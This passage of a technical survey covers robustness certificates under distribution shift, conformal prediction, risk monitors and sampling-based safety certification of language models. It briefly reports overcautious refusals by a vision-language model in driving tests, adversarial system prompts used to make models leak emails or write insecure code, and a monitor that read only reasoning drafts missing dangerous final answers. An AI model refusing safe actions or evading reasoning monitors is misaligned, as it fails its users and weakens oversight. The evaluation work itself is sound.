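Earlier Wasserstein certificates leave the classifier as it is, but they need a limit on how sensitive it is. The simplest uses the Lipschitz constant L of the loss. If the data move by ε on average, then

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + Lε

For a network whose proven Lipschitz bound is 3,300, like the twenty-layer example in the section on built-in limits, even an average movement of 0.001 adds 3.3 to the bound on average loss, which makes it useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as LipNeXt, avoid this problem. The bound also needs a loss that changes gradually, so it can't be applied directly to the error rate, because the error on a single input jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

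*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) uses a more refined bound. Suppose an attacker changes each image to increase the loss, and define the attacker's score as the loss minus a penalty of γ times the squared distance the image moves. The average loss after the attack equals the average score plus the average penalty. If the average squared distance is at most ρ, the average penalty is at most γρ, so the worst-case average loss is at most γρ plus the average of the highest possible scores. This holds for every γ of at least zero, so the developer can choose the value that gives the lowest bound. The training procedure also applies these worst-case changes to training images and adds the results to the training data.

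The highest net gain for each image is difficult to find. A search that stops at a lower peak would underestimate the risk, and the certificate would be false. If the slope of the loss changes slowly enough and γ is large enough, there is only one peak, and a standard search finds it. ReLU networks do not qualify because they have kinks where the slope jumps. For smooth networks, the required γ can grow quickly with depth. If γ has to be 1,000, the term γρ exceeds 1 for any ρ above 0.001.

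Weber and colleagues compared both methods with their own on an artificial task with two clouds of points in a plane. The networks were tiny, and the basic version had two hidden layers of a few neurons each. The bound of Sinha and colleagues soon became vacuous as the clouds moved. Both Wasserstein bounds loosened when the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed.

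The Hellinger distance works well on this task because the clouds are broad and still overlap after they move. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1, so shifting it by 1 gives ρ = 0.34. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same shift would give ρ above 0.99999, and the Hellinger bound would be useless as well.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) addresses robust overfitting in Wasserstein training. Robust overfitting occurs when a network is much more robust on its training data than on new data.

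### A flawed proof from 2026

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) aims to connect these bounds with neural network verification. A verifier would supply a proven limit on the network's sensitivity, and the product of that limit and the Wasserstein distance would bound the increase in risk. The paper assumes covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same. The bound in its main theorem has the form R(P) + Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the network times that of the loss function.

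The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A model that always outputs 0 has a Lipschitz constant of 0. In the original data, 99% of inputs are 0.49 and 1% are 0.51, so the model's error rate is 1%. Now let every input be 0.51. The labeling rule has not changed, and the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.02. By the theorem, the new error rate should be at most 1%, but it is 100%.

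The error is in a lemma that compares the expected loss at two different inputs but uses the first input's label probabilities for both. This ignores cases where the correct label changes while the model's output stays the same. The bound holds if every input keeps its label as it moves, which is what Kumar and colleagues require. One worked example in the paper meets this condition, so the error doesn't affect it. With that condition, however, the theorem is the same as the older Lipschitz bound. Limiting how quickly the label probabilities can change between inputs would also repair the bound, but a hospital would then have to justify that limit too.

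### Which shifts each method covers

The three main certificates differ in what they require and in the shifts they can handle:

| | Sinha and colleagues | Weber and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Wasserstein | Hellinger | Wasserstein |
| Requirement | Smooth network and loss | Bounded loss | Random change to every input |
| Largest images tested | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 and SVHN photographs |
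| Suitable shifts | Small movements of the inputs | Changes in how common known cases are | Changes within a chosen family |
| Main weakness | Bounds loosen with network size | No guarantee if all the data are new | No guarantee outside the family |

Kumar and colleagues' method could run on much larger networks than the ones they tested, since it also treats the network as a black box. Its main limitation is that the chosen family of transformations must account for the whole shift. If even 1% of hospital B's X-rays cannot result from applying those transformations to hospital A's, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the certificate no longer applies. The same happens if pneumonia becomes more or less common, because the distance between X-rays with different labels is infinite.

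Weber and colleagues' method has nearly the opposite strengths. It can handle a moderate change in the frequency of pneumonia, but it may fail if every image is slightly brighter.

One can combine the two kinds of guarantee by treating the shift as two steps. Suppose a randomized classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the brightness parameter, is wrong on 10% of hospital A's X-rays. First, the share of patients with pneumonia falls from one in five to one in fifty, a total variation distance of 0.18, which can raise the error rate to as much as 28%. Then a new scanner changes the brightness of the images by an average of 0.25σ, which can add up to 10 more points. The error rate at hospital B is at most 38% if these two changes account for all the differences between the hospitals' data.

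## Finding out how far deployment data have moved

A certificate for every shift of size at most ρ covers hospital B only if its data lie within ρ of hospital A's. Hospital B usually has thousands of its own X-rays but few confirmed diagnoses for them. Comparing the two hospitals' images can show that the shift is too large for the certificate but cannot show that it is small enough.

### Two worlds with the same images

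Suppose 10% of hospital B's X-rays show a faint haze that never occurs at hospital A, and the classifier labels all of them "no pneumonia". In one case, the haze comes from the scanner and these patients are all healthy. In another, it is an early sign of pneumonia and they are all ill. Hospital A's labelled X-rays and hospital B's unlabelled ones are the same in both cases, so any program that estimates the error rate from them must give the same answer in both, even though the true error rates differ by 10 percentage points.

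Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) turned this kind of example into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their simplest construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points occur only in the training data and all have label 0. The even-numbered points occur only in the new data, and their labels are either all 0 or all 1. With 1,000 points of each kind, no interval's probability differs by more than 0.001 between the two data sets, so they look almost identical. Covariate shift also holds, because the two sets share no points on which their labels could conflict. But any learned classifier's error rates on the new data under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

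More data does not help, because the theorem covers every learning method and every sample size. Ben-David and colleagues also showed that a guarantee is possible if the two input distributions are close and one classifier from a known, simple family does well on both. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition, and adds nothing once both hold. Hospital B can check whether the inputs are close, but checking the other condition requires labels that it does not have. Even under strong assumptions, learning may require a lot of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, describes settings where the necessary sample size grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the sample can be unlabelled.

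Those results are about learning a classifier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result for measuring the accuracy of an existing one in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions leave a single possible P(Y|X) there. If two versions remain, a classifier that returns a label less likely under the first than under the second wherever they disagree will make more errors under the first. The available data fit both versions, so they can't show which error rate is correct.

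Assuming either covariate shift or label shift leaves only one possible version of hospital B's data, but the hospital has to know which shift it faces. Suppose half of hospital A's patients have pneumonia, and X-rays look cloudy for 90% of those patients and 30% of the healthy ones. A classifier that calls every cloudy image pneumonia is wrong on 20% of patients. At hospital B, 84% of the images are cloudy. If this is label shift, 90% of its patients have pneumonia and the error rate falls to 12%. If it is covariate shift, three quarters of the patients with cloudy images have pneumonia, as at hospital A, and the error rate rises to 23%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both cases.

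Unlabelled images do provide a lower limit on the shift. Hospital B could train a second classifier to predict which hospital an X-ray came from. If it is right on 60% of a new set of X-rays, drawn equally from the two hospitals, the total variation distance is at least 0.2 (twice the accuracy minus one), apart from sampling error, and a certificate for distances up to 0.1 does not apply. An accuracy of 50% would not show that the shift is small, because a better classifier might find a difference, and the labels may have changed even if the images have not.

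### Sets of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of labels instead of a single label and guarantees that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

A hospital collects 99 labelled X-rays that played no part in training. Each gets a score, for instance 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new X-ray, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new X-ray comes from the same distribution as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label.

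This works for any network, however large or inaccurate. A less accurate network produces larger sets, though, and a doctor learns nothing from a set containing both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The 90% is also an average over patients and calibration samples.

The argument breaks down when hospital B uses hospital A's threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired it by weighting the scores. Let w(x) be the probability of input x at hospital B divided by its probability at hospital A. For a new input x, calibration score i gets the share

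pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new input's share is w(x) divided by the same total, and it goes to an infinitely high score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 90%.

Suppose older patients make up 20% of hospital A's patients and 80% of hospital B's, and the hospitals do not otherwise differ. An older patient then has a weight of 4 and a younger one a weight of 0.25. The calibration sample has 80 younger and 19 older patients, and the nine highest scores all belong to older ones. The ordinary threshold lies below these nine scores, so it would fail for nearly half of older patients. For a new older patient, the weights total 100, so each older patient's score has a share of 4%, as does the infinite score. Only one of the nine can now stay above the threshold, which rises from the tenth-highest score to the second-highest.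 The threshold can also fall if easy cases become more common, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90%:

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
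| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

### When the weights are estimates

To estimate the weights, one trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. This was easy for the wing data, which have only five input variables. It also helped that Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift themselves, using a formula of the kind that logistic regression, one of their two estimation methods, assumes. Their other method, random forests, gave p = 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so they had to limit p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

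Images make this problem far worse. If hospital B's scanner leaves a recognizable mark on every X-ray, a good classifier separates the two hospitals' X-rays perfectly, and none from hospital A resembles the new ones enough to get a useful weight. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every kind of input found at hospital B also occurs at hospital A. *KMM-CP* (2026), which estimates weights by kernel mean matching, states the same condition.

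Even finite weights can make the guarantee useless. In the example with 99 patients, a new patient with a weight of 11 would alone account for more than 10% of the total weight, so the threshold would be infinite and the prediction set would contain every label. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which by a common rule of thumb is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 99 patients are equivalent to about 30 equally weighted patients.

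If the estimated weights are wrong, the coverage guarantee holds for a population other than hospital B's. If that population is at total variation distance 0.05 from hospital B's, coverage at hospital B can fall 5 percentage points below the target. To bound this loss, hospital B again needs to know a distance. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid needing the distance when the shift comes entirely from a few known variables. For instance, if hospitals differ only in their mix of men and women, hospital B needs to report only that mix, and nobody has to compare the images.

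*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it holds with high probability for the particular calibration sample a hospital has. In one example, a small group is 21 times as common in the new data, while everyone else is about as common as before. Older bounds scale with the largest weight, so they treat the calibration sample as if it were 21 times smaller. By the rule of thumb above, the real loss is only about a sixth of the sample. The paper also extends its guarantee to estimated weights and gives a certified way to choose where to cut off large ones.

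*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the weights for label shift are ratios of label frequencies. Hospital B can estimate these ratios from unlabelled X-rays. If a classifier raises the alarm for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of healthy ones, an alarm rate of 11.6% implies that 2% of patients have pneumonia. But a new scanner that causes false alarms would also raise the alarm rate, and the hospital couldn't distinguish this from an outbreak using the alarm rate alone.

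### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

If the correct labels become known soon after each prediction, nobody has to assume anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, recalculate the permitted miss rate after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, and αₜ is the rate used to set the threshold at step t. errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the value of γ in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level only if the sets miss 10% of the time.

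Most of the proof consists of showing that αₜ cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once αₜ drops below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. A similar argument stops it from going far above 1. Because αₜ stays within these limits, its increases after successes and its decreases after misses must nearly cancel. When αₜ starts at 0.1, the miss rate after T predictions differs from 10% by at most 181/T for any sequence of data. This bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 after 10,000.

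Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily price swings of 12 stocks. They show four for which a fixed α clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept coverage close to 90% over two-year windows, and they report that it did well on all 12. They also describe an earlier method that uses one cautious threshold for every distribution within a fixed distance, so its user has to choose the distance without seeing any data from the shift.

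The long-run guarantee gives very little assurance about the next patient. A program that listed every label for nine of every ten patients and no label for the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage and be useless. The misses can also all occur in one group of patients, or cluster just after a new scanner arrives. A stock's price swing is known the next day, but a confirmed diagnosis may take weeks, or never come if the hospital sent the patient home.

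### Estimating the error rate without labels

Some methods estimate the error rate from unlabelled data, though the estimate will sometimes be wrong. Garg and colleagues proposed one called average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a classifier is wrong on 10% of hospital A's test images, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below. If 17% of hospital B's images fall below that level, ATC estimates a 17% error rate there.

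ATC is often very accurate. On natural shifts of ImageNet, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with at least 5.8 for the other methods in the test. It did much worse on images of subtypes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known category, where its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. Hospital B cannot tell from an ATC estimate which of these situations it is in.

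Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper bound instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on hospital A's images and to disagree with it as often as possible on hospital B's. The critic stands in for the unknown correct labels. If even a critic trained for the purpose cannot disagree much, the correct labels probably do not either. With D for the rate of disagreement and n for the number of images, the bound is

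error at B ≤ error at A + D_B − D_A + √((n_A + 4n_B) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_A n_B))

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of hospital A's images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of images at hospital A and 15% at hospital B. With 10,000 images from each hospital and 99% confidence, the last term is 3.4 points, so the error rate at hospital B is at most 25.4%.

The bound depends on one assumption, that the gap in disagreement is at least as large for the critic as for the correct labels. This is reasonable when a critic can pick out the hazy X-rays, since one that calls them all pneumonia adds 10 points to the bound, which then holds in both worlds. But the critic is a linear function of the network's own internal features or final scores, so it cannot pick out the hazy X-rays if the network has learned to ignore haze. The bound will then be too low if those X-rays show pneumonia.

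Some training methods cause exactly this blindness. Domain-adversarial training pushes a network towards features that look the same for both data sources, so Rosenfeld and Garg expected their bound to fail there more often. They tested networks on 11 image datasets:

| Method | Valid, ordinary training | Average distance from true error rate | Valid, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
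| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 points | 18.3% |
| Critic using all features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using final scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 75.0% |
| Final scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 points | 41.7% |

"Valid" means the true error rate was no higher than the predicted one. The distances in the table are for ordinary training. ATC's predictions were valid only 30% of the time, while an unbiased estimate would be valid about half the time, so ATC tends to underestimate the error rate. It was not designed to give an upper bound.

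The critic also has to be good at finding disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an unsuitable training objective finds too little, so the bound looks tight but may be false. The paper proposes a better objective and tests it on natural shifts and on target data chosen by an adversary.

### Raising an alarm

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses labels that arrive after the predictions to detect when a model has become unacceptably worse. Because many shifts do no harm, it tests for a rise in the error rate rather than a change in the data.

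The obvious approach is to run an ordinary statistical test every week, but false alarms accumulate. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and new data each time, a hospital would have at least one in about 93% of years. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, which is a series of limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however long the monitoring lasts. The program raises the alarm when

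lower limit on error at B > upper limit on error at A + tolerance

If each limit fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. For example, if the upper limit on hospital A's error rate is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower limit on hospital B's error rate exceeds 17.5%. The guarantee still holds if the data keep drifting, provided that the cases are independent, but the test then concerns the average error rate since monitoring began.

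In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of the distortions. In another experiment, a conformal-style method produced sets of labels for CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently pushed coverage more than 5 percentage points below its earlier level.

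An average over the whole history reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 patients and then jumps to 25%, the average needs another 10,000 patients to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer limits the probability of ever having a false alarm, but if each test has a failure probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is still at least 1/δ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger rises in the loss sooner.

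The main drawback of these monitors is that they need labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference, which combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones and uses the true ones to correct bias in the rest. The method keeps the limit on false alarms. None of these monitors uses the model's internals, so they work for networks of any size. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate is low, because the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, and a monitor with few labels may raise no alarm for a long time while the error rate is high.

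### Assuming structure instead of distance

Causal methods focus on what has changed in the data rather than how far the data have moved. They assume that some mechanisms that produce the data stay the same everywhere and only certain others change. If that is true, a guarantee can cover very large shifts.

One popular version trains a neural network to find features whose distribution is the same at both hospitals. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which a network has such features and a low error rate on the training data but still fails on the new data. This can happen under label shift. Suppose the network makes no errors at hospital A, where 20% of patients have pneumonia. If its features have the same distribution at hospital B, it diagnoses pneumonia in 20% of patients there too.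 Only 2% of hospital B's patients have pneumonia, so the network is wrong on at least 18% of them.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how much a causal assumption can guarantee when the training data do not reveal the whole mechanism. In their linear model,

X = A + η,  Y = βX + ξ

For example, X could be the dose of a drug, Y the patient's improvement, and A the hospital's dosing policy, which is the only part that changes between hospitals. Doctors also adjust the dose to the severity of the illness (η), and severity affects improvement directly (ξ), so η and ξ are correlated.

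Let η have variance 1 and let c be its covariance with ξ. At a single hospital where A is always zero, the best predictor of Y has slope β + c, and we cannot determine β and c separately from the data. Suppose this predictor has a mean squared error of 1 there. At a hospital where the average of A² is M, its error is 1 + c²M, which is 5 when c = 0.5 and M = 16. We could determine β with data from a second hospital that has a different dosing policy. For c = 0.5, a predictor with slope β has an error of 1.25, however large the policy change.

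Without the second hospital, c remains unknown. If it could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, no slope can guarantee an error below 1 + 0.25M. Kostin and colleagues use the term worst-case robust risk for the quantity behind this limit, which is the highest error over all permitted shifts and all mechanisms that fit the training data. Its minimum is the best guarantee any algorithm could give. They prove that existing robust methods do not reach this minimum in their linear setting. On gene-expression data, those methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unseen environments, and a method that allowed for the unknown part of the mechanism generalized better.

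Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, apply similar reasoning to treatment effects. Their example is a respiratory therapy that researchers tested in city hospitals and a rural region wants to adopt. The classical theory of transportability starts from a causal diagram that marks where the two populations differ, and either gives an exact formula for the rural effect or shows that none exists. The new method gives an interval instead, even without rural data, but its user has to state how far the marked mechanisms might shift.

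It offers a general certificate, which covers shifts in any direction up to the stated radius, and a directional one, which also uses a declared sign and size for the expected shift. Suppose the therapy shortens illness by 2 days in the city, and differences in air quality could change this by up to half a day. The general interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5 days. If the user declares that cleaner air can only help, the interval shrinks to 2 to 2.5 days. This narrower interval is wrong if the rural effect is 1.8 days. In tests on simulated data and an ecological dataset, the directional intervals were several times narrower where both kinds were informative, and in some cases only the directional ones were informative. The intervals contained the true effect when the radius was large enough for the actual shift. The radius therefore plays the same role as ρ, and someone still has to justify it.

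### Before and after deployment

Hospital B does not need to measure how far its data have moved if it can label some of them. A random sample of 300 of its own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses gives a direct bound on the network's error rate there. That bound applies to the period the sample came from, and a new scanner or outbreak can make it out of date.

Suppose hospital B takes 100 X-rays a day, diagnoses take two weeks to confirm, and a new scanner arrives. The classifier will have assessed 1,400 patients before the monitor receives its first label from the new machine. If a certificate limits the error rate to 28% for shifts of this size, the expected number of wrong results among those patients is at most 392. Without a certificate, all 1,400 results could be wrong. The monitor limits how long the errors continue once labels start to arrive.

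Comparing unlabelled images gives hospital B a partial check before the labels arrive. If a few days of X-rays from the new scanner show a distance above ρ, the hospital knows that the certificate no longer applies and can go back to human readers before any diagnosis is confirmed. Otherwise, it has to rely on its assumption about ρ until the labels arrive.

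## Certifying language models by sampling prompts

Hospital B might also want a guarantee that a language model answering patients' questions almost never recommends a dangerous dose. The proofs described so far are poorly suited to such a model.

Robustness certificates for language models need a perturbation set, but distances between texts do not match differences in meaning. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "I'm on warfarin, is ibuprofen OK?" share few tokens but ask the same thing, while adding "not" to an instruction changes one token and reverses its meaning. Certificates based on token-level smoothing count changed tokens, so they would treat the two questions as far apart and the two opposite instructions as close.

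The output is also much larger than a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible answers of 32 tokens. The model usually picks each token at random from a distribution it computes, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. The requirement also concerns what the answer means, and the model has no internal score for "safe medical advice" that a verifier could check in the way it proves that one label's score stays above another's.

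Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, add that methods which analyse a network's weights do not scale to these models, lose too much precision and cannot be used when the weights are secret. They also argue that isolated failures are inevitable when the space of possible prompts is so large. If so, the claim that a model never fails is false and cannot be proved, so they bound how often it fails instead.

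### From prompts to a failure rate

The developer defines a distribution of prompts, draws prompts from it independently and runs the model on each. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks every answer as acceptable or not. The Clopper-Pearson bound turns the number of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate.

By the same calculation as for hospital B's 300 X-rays, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 prompts, all with acceptable answers. Allowing one failure raises this to about 47,000 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 meets the requirement but would pass the 30,000-prompt test only 22% of the time. To pass about three times in four, a model would need a true rate near 1 in 100,000.

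Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. The rate is an average over prompts and over the model's randomly sampled outputs, so it could come from the model failing rarely on every prompt or always failing on one prompt in 10,000.

### A language for prompt distributions

Lumos is a programming language for defining these distributions. A Lumos program stores pieces of text in a graph and links the pieces that can go together. On each run, the program picks pieces at random, with probabilities the programmer sets, and inserts them into a template to make a prompt. The program then sends the prompt to the model and records the judge's verdict. After the chosen number of runs, it computes the bound.

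In one program, the pieces are questions that might draw out harmful answers, and links join questions with similar meanings. A random path through three questions becomes a conversation, which counts as safe only if all three answers are safe. Other programs compare two answers, for example to prompts that differ only in whether an engineer is male or female. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for every task in the paper, although the researchers had to reword some task descriptions up to three times.

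The bound requires independent runs, so in Lumos outside tools may not carry anything over from one run to the next. A language model acting as judge has to start a new session for every answer. Otherwise one lenient verdict could influence many later ones, and 30,000 verdicts would provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models with seven billion parameters that answer questions about images. A driving simulator drew the road scenes. In the right-turn test, the road was always clear and the model had to say that a turn was possible. These are the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers, based on about 200 scenes each:

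| Test | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Recognizing an obstacle | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Recognizing an obstacle | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

In the example shown, Qwen2-VL advised against the turn because of poor visibility, so its near-total failure in rain may be mostly excess caution. LLaVA's answer that a car need not stop for a barrier in plain view was a more dangerous mistake. Each interval has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the chance that all twelve are right could be as low as 54%.

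### Bounding every possible answer

A single sampled answer reveals little about the other answers a model might give to the same prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total probability of acceptable answers to one prompt, and the bound holds with certainty.

In BEAVER's worked example, a user asks a model for a command that lists files. An answer is unacceptable if it deletes files, changes permissions or accesses the password file. BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of each possible first word, such as 60% for "ls" and 12% for the deletion command "rm". It then takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model again to get the possible next words, and repeats. Whenever an answer is complete, a checking program accepts or rejects it. After eight runs, the accepted answers have a total probability of 58% and the rejected ones 9%. The other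 33% is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 58% and 91%.

BEAVER stops when every undecided answer is less probable than a chosen tolerance, here 8%. No other search order could reach this point in fewer runs. An answer can never be more probable than its beginning, so any method has to extend every unfinished answer above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

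If the checker can reject an answer as soon as a forbidden command appears, BEAVER can discard both "rm" and the permissions command at once. Together they have a probability of 17%, which lowers the upper limit to 83%. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model provably gives an unacceptable answer more than 10% of the time, so this prompt counts as risky.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. For each task they combined 32 to 50 requests with 100 to 200 system prompts that push the model to misbehave, and drew 300 combinations at random. BEAVER bounded the answers to each one, and a Clopper-Pearson interval extended the result to the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least these shares of the prompts are risky:

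| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

These figures can show that a model is risky but not that it is safe, because undecided prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, BEAVER found 103 prompts risky and 54 safe, and left 143 undecided. The true share of risky prompts could therefore be above 80%.

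Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a method that samples complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the runs. But both methods are designed to give certain results. An ordinary statistical test takes much less computation when a prompt nearly always produces toxic answers, since two toxic answers out of two show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 22%. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its result for a prompt does not depend on chance.

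The answers in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens, because the number of possible answers grows so quickly with length. Lowering the tolerance tenfold takes five to seven times as many runs. For models that write out their reasoning first, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the short answer that followed. On the coding task, when the draft code in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before the dangerous line, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

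### Failures too rare to sample

If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a million times, a tester needs to sample about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Until one appears, the tester can't prove a lower bound above zero on the failure rate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers, using the model's internal activity to estimate which branches are most likely to turn harmful. They then add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers they find, which gives a lower bound on the failure rate.

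The sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search is, because any answers the program missed could only add to it. With about 1,000 generated tokens per test, the program gave lower limits on that probability from around 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶ on models such as Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers. In one test, that budget allowed only about a dozen answers, so sampling showed only that the harm rate was below 26%.

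A limit of 10⁻⁶ matters for a service with millions of users, but a limit of 10⁻³⁴ has no practical meaning. The method can prove that a model is capable of harm but never that it is safe. Each result covers one prompt, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. When Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method, it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER. For Gemma-3-12B on toxic text, for example, it identified 20 of 50 prompts as risky, while BEAVER identified 47. However, the comparison used a 10% threshold for the probability of harm, and the method was designed for much rarer events.

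### When the judge makes mistakes

People cannot read 30,000 answers for every new model, so developers often use a language model as the judge. If the judge misses half of all failures, a model that fails 8% of the time appears to fail 4% of the time.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by having people label a small sample too. The sample gives estimates of the judge's catch rate t, the share of real failures it flags, and its false alarm rate f, the share of good answers it flags. A model whose true failure rate is exactly α would have a share

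α′ = f + (t − f)α

of its answers flagged. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than

α′ − 1.645 √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀ )

where N is the number of answers the judge has marked, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-labelled sample. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of passing a bad model to about 5%. The terms under the root allow for chance in the judge's sample and in the estimates of t and f.

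Suppose the limit α is 5% and 20 of 1,000 human-labelled answers are failures. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 good answers, so t is 90% and f is 5%. A model at the limit would have 9.25% of its answers flagged. With 30,000 answers marked by the judge, the pass mark is 8.0%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of 3.5%. With the 1,000 human labels alone, a model could have up to 38 failures, or 3.8%, and still pass, so adding the judge's 30,000 verdicts makes the test slightly harder to pass.

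Feng and colleagues derive exactly when a judge helps. By their formula, this judge would help if the limit were 25% and the true failure rate 20%. It does not help when the limit is 5% and the true rate 2%, because its false alarms then outnumber the real failures.

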